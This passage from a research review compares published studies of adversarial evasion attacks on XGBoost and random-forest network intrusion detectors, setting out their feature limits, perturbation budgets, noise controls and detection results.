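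Earlier work on network data found that such restrictions gave little protection. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, made the attacker obey the rules of network protocols and still caused misclassification rates above 95 per cent. When the attacker could change only five randomly chosen features, the attack succeeded about half the time. Their main attack uses the model's derivatives, so it can be used against a tree only by transferring examples made for another model. They also measured changes by the number of features altered, which is a very different limit from Zaro's.

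Ordinary tree ensembles on corrected CIC-IDS2017 data are a closer counterexample. In *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection*, Vitorino, Silva and colleagues (2024) trained detectors on 24 features, nearly all about timing. The random forest detected 99.92 per cent of unaltered attacks and XGBoost detected 99.94 per cent. After up to 15 rounds of changes to the attacks that kept related features consistent, each model detected 0.01 per cent.

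These detectors had no information about packet sizes or flags. Vitorino and colleagues don't list any of the 24 features as fixed or state a maximum size for the changes. The detectors' thresholds were probably also higher, since only 0.11 and 0.06 per cent of harmless flows triggered an alert. Adding one copy of each attack flow, altered in a simple way, to the training data raised detection under attack to 99.08 per cent for the forest and 99.64 per cent for XGBoost.

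Rajhans and Khawarev also let the attacks alter any feature. On encrypted traffic from the HIKARI-2021 data set, XGBoost's accuracy was 0.999 on unaltered flows. Its average accuracy was 0.997 under ZOO and 0.438 under Square Attack.

### XGBoost with every feature open

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, two neural networks pretrained on many tables. These models classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at prediction time, without further training. XGBoost was a conventional baseline. The attacker could change all 75 features that remained after data cleaning.

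For each model, Nassiri and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate its probabilities, ran 50 steps of PGD on the imitation and tested the altered rows on the original. The imitations agreed with the originals on about 98 to 99 per cent of unaltered rows, whereas the 2016 substitute had agreed with its decision tree on 61 per cent.

They also added random noise to each row, within the same budget as the attack, and subtracted the noise's success rate from the attack's. On CIC-IDS2017 the gap reached 38.5 percentage points for XGBoost at ε = 0.30, so the attack changed at least that share of the predictions that had been correct. On N-BaIoT, a data set of traffic from household devices, the attack succeeded on 64.7 per cent of rows at ε = 0.50 and random noise on 26.1 per cent.

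The 2016 transfer experiments lacked this control, which changes how some of the results should be read. For TabICL on CIC-IDS2017, the gap fell from 0.351 at ε = 0.05 to 0.006 at ε = 0.50. At the larger budget, nearly any change made the model misclassify, so the direction hardly mattered.

However, noise with the same budget is usually smaller than the attack's changes. Nassiri and colleagues drew each feature's noise evenly from −ε to ε, so its average size is ε/2, while PGD tends to push features all the way to the limit. If a threshold is 0.8ε from a feature's value, their noise crosses it 10 per cent of the time, but a random move of the full ε crosses it half the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from the size of the changes. Zaro's random signs are a fairer comparison because they use the full budget. The difference in size doesn't affect the finding that XGBoost was vulnerable,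 because the attack did fool it.

### Whether the results conflict

The three studies attacked XGBoost on data with the same name, but little else about their tests matches.

| | Zaro | Nassiri and colleagues | Vitorino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data release | corrected | not stated | corrected |
| Features, and how many could change | 82, of which 42 | 75, all | 24, none listed as fixed |
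| Scaling for ε | logarithm, then standard deviation | standard deviation only | no ε stated |
| Training rows | about 121,000 | 2,000 | about 521,000 |
| Counts as a success | an attack flow avoids an alert | any correct label changes | an attack flow gets the label "benign" |
| XGBoost under attack | 0.3 to 0.7 per cent evaded at 0.5 in the exact search | at least 38.5 per cent changed at 0.30 | over 99.9 per cent evaded |

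The same ε allows different changes in the first two studies. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a budget of 0.30 in Nassiri and colleagues' scaling lets the attacker add 9 seconds, which turns a 0.1-second flow into a 9.1-second one. In Zaro's scaling, a typical feature at ε = 0.5 can grow fivefold, so the same flow can reach only 0.5 seconds. But a 20-second flow can reach 29 seconds in the first scaling and 100 in the second. Neither budget covers every change the other allows, and converting one study's ε to the other's requires the data.

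Data cleaning by Nassiri and colleagues offers some indirect support for Zaro's explanation. They removed seven features because a single threshold on any one of them could separate attacks from harmless traffic with more than 97 per cent accuracy. Four of the seven describe the server's packets. Zaro's detectors could use those four but his attacker could not change them, so trees that relied on them would be hard to fool. However, the attacker could change the other three, and the two studies may have used different releases of the data.

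Zaro's result is strong evidence that two particular ensembles resist changes to 42 features within his budgets. It comes from one preprint, and he reports the exact search for only one data set. On a second set of traffic, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest and XGBoost kept detection rates of 99.8 and 99.1 per cent at budgets up to 0.2, but these figures cover only transferred attacks and score queries. His code and the results of each run are public, so other researchers can repeat the exact search and allow changes to the remaining 40 features as well.
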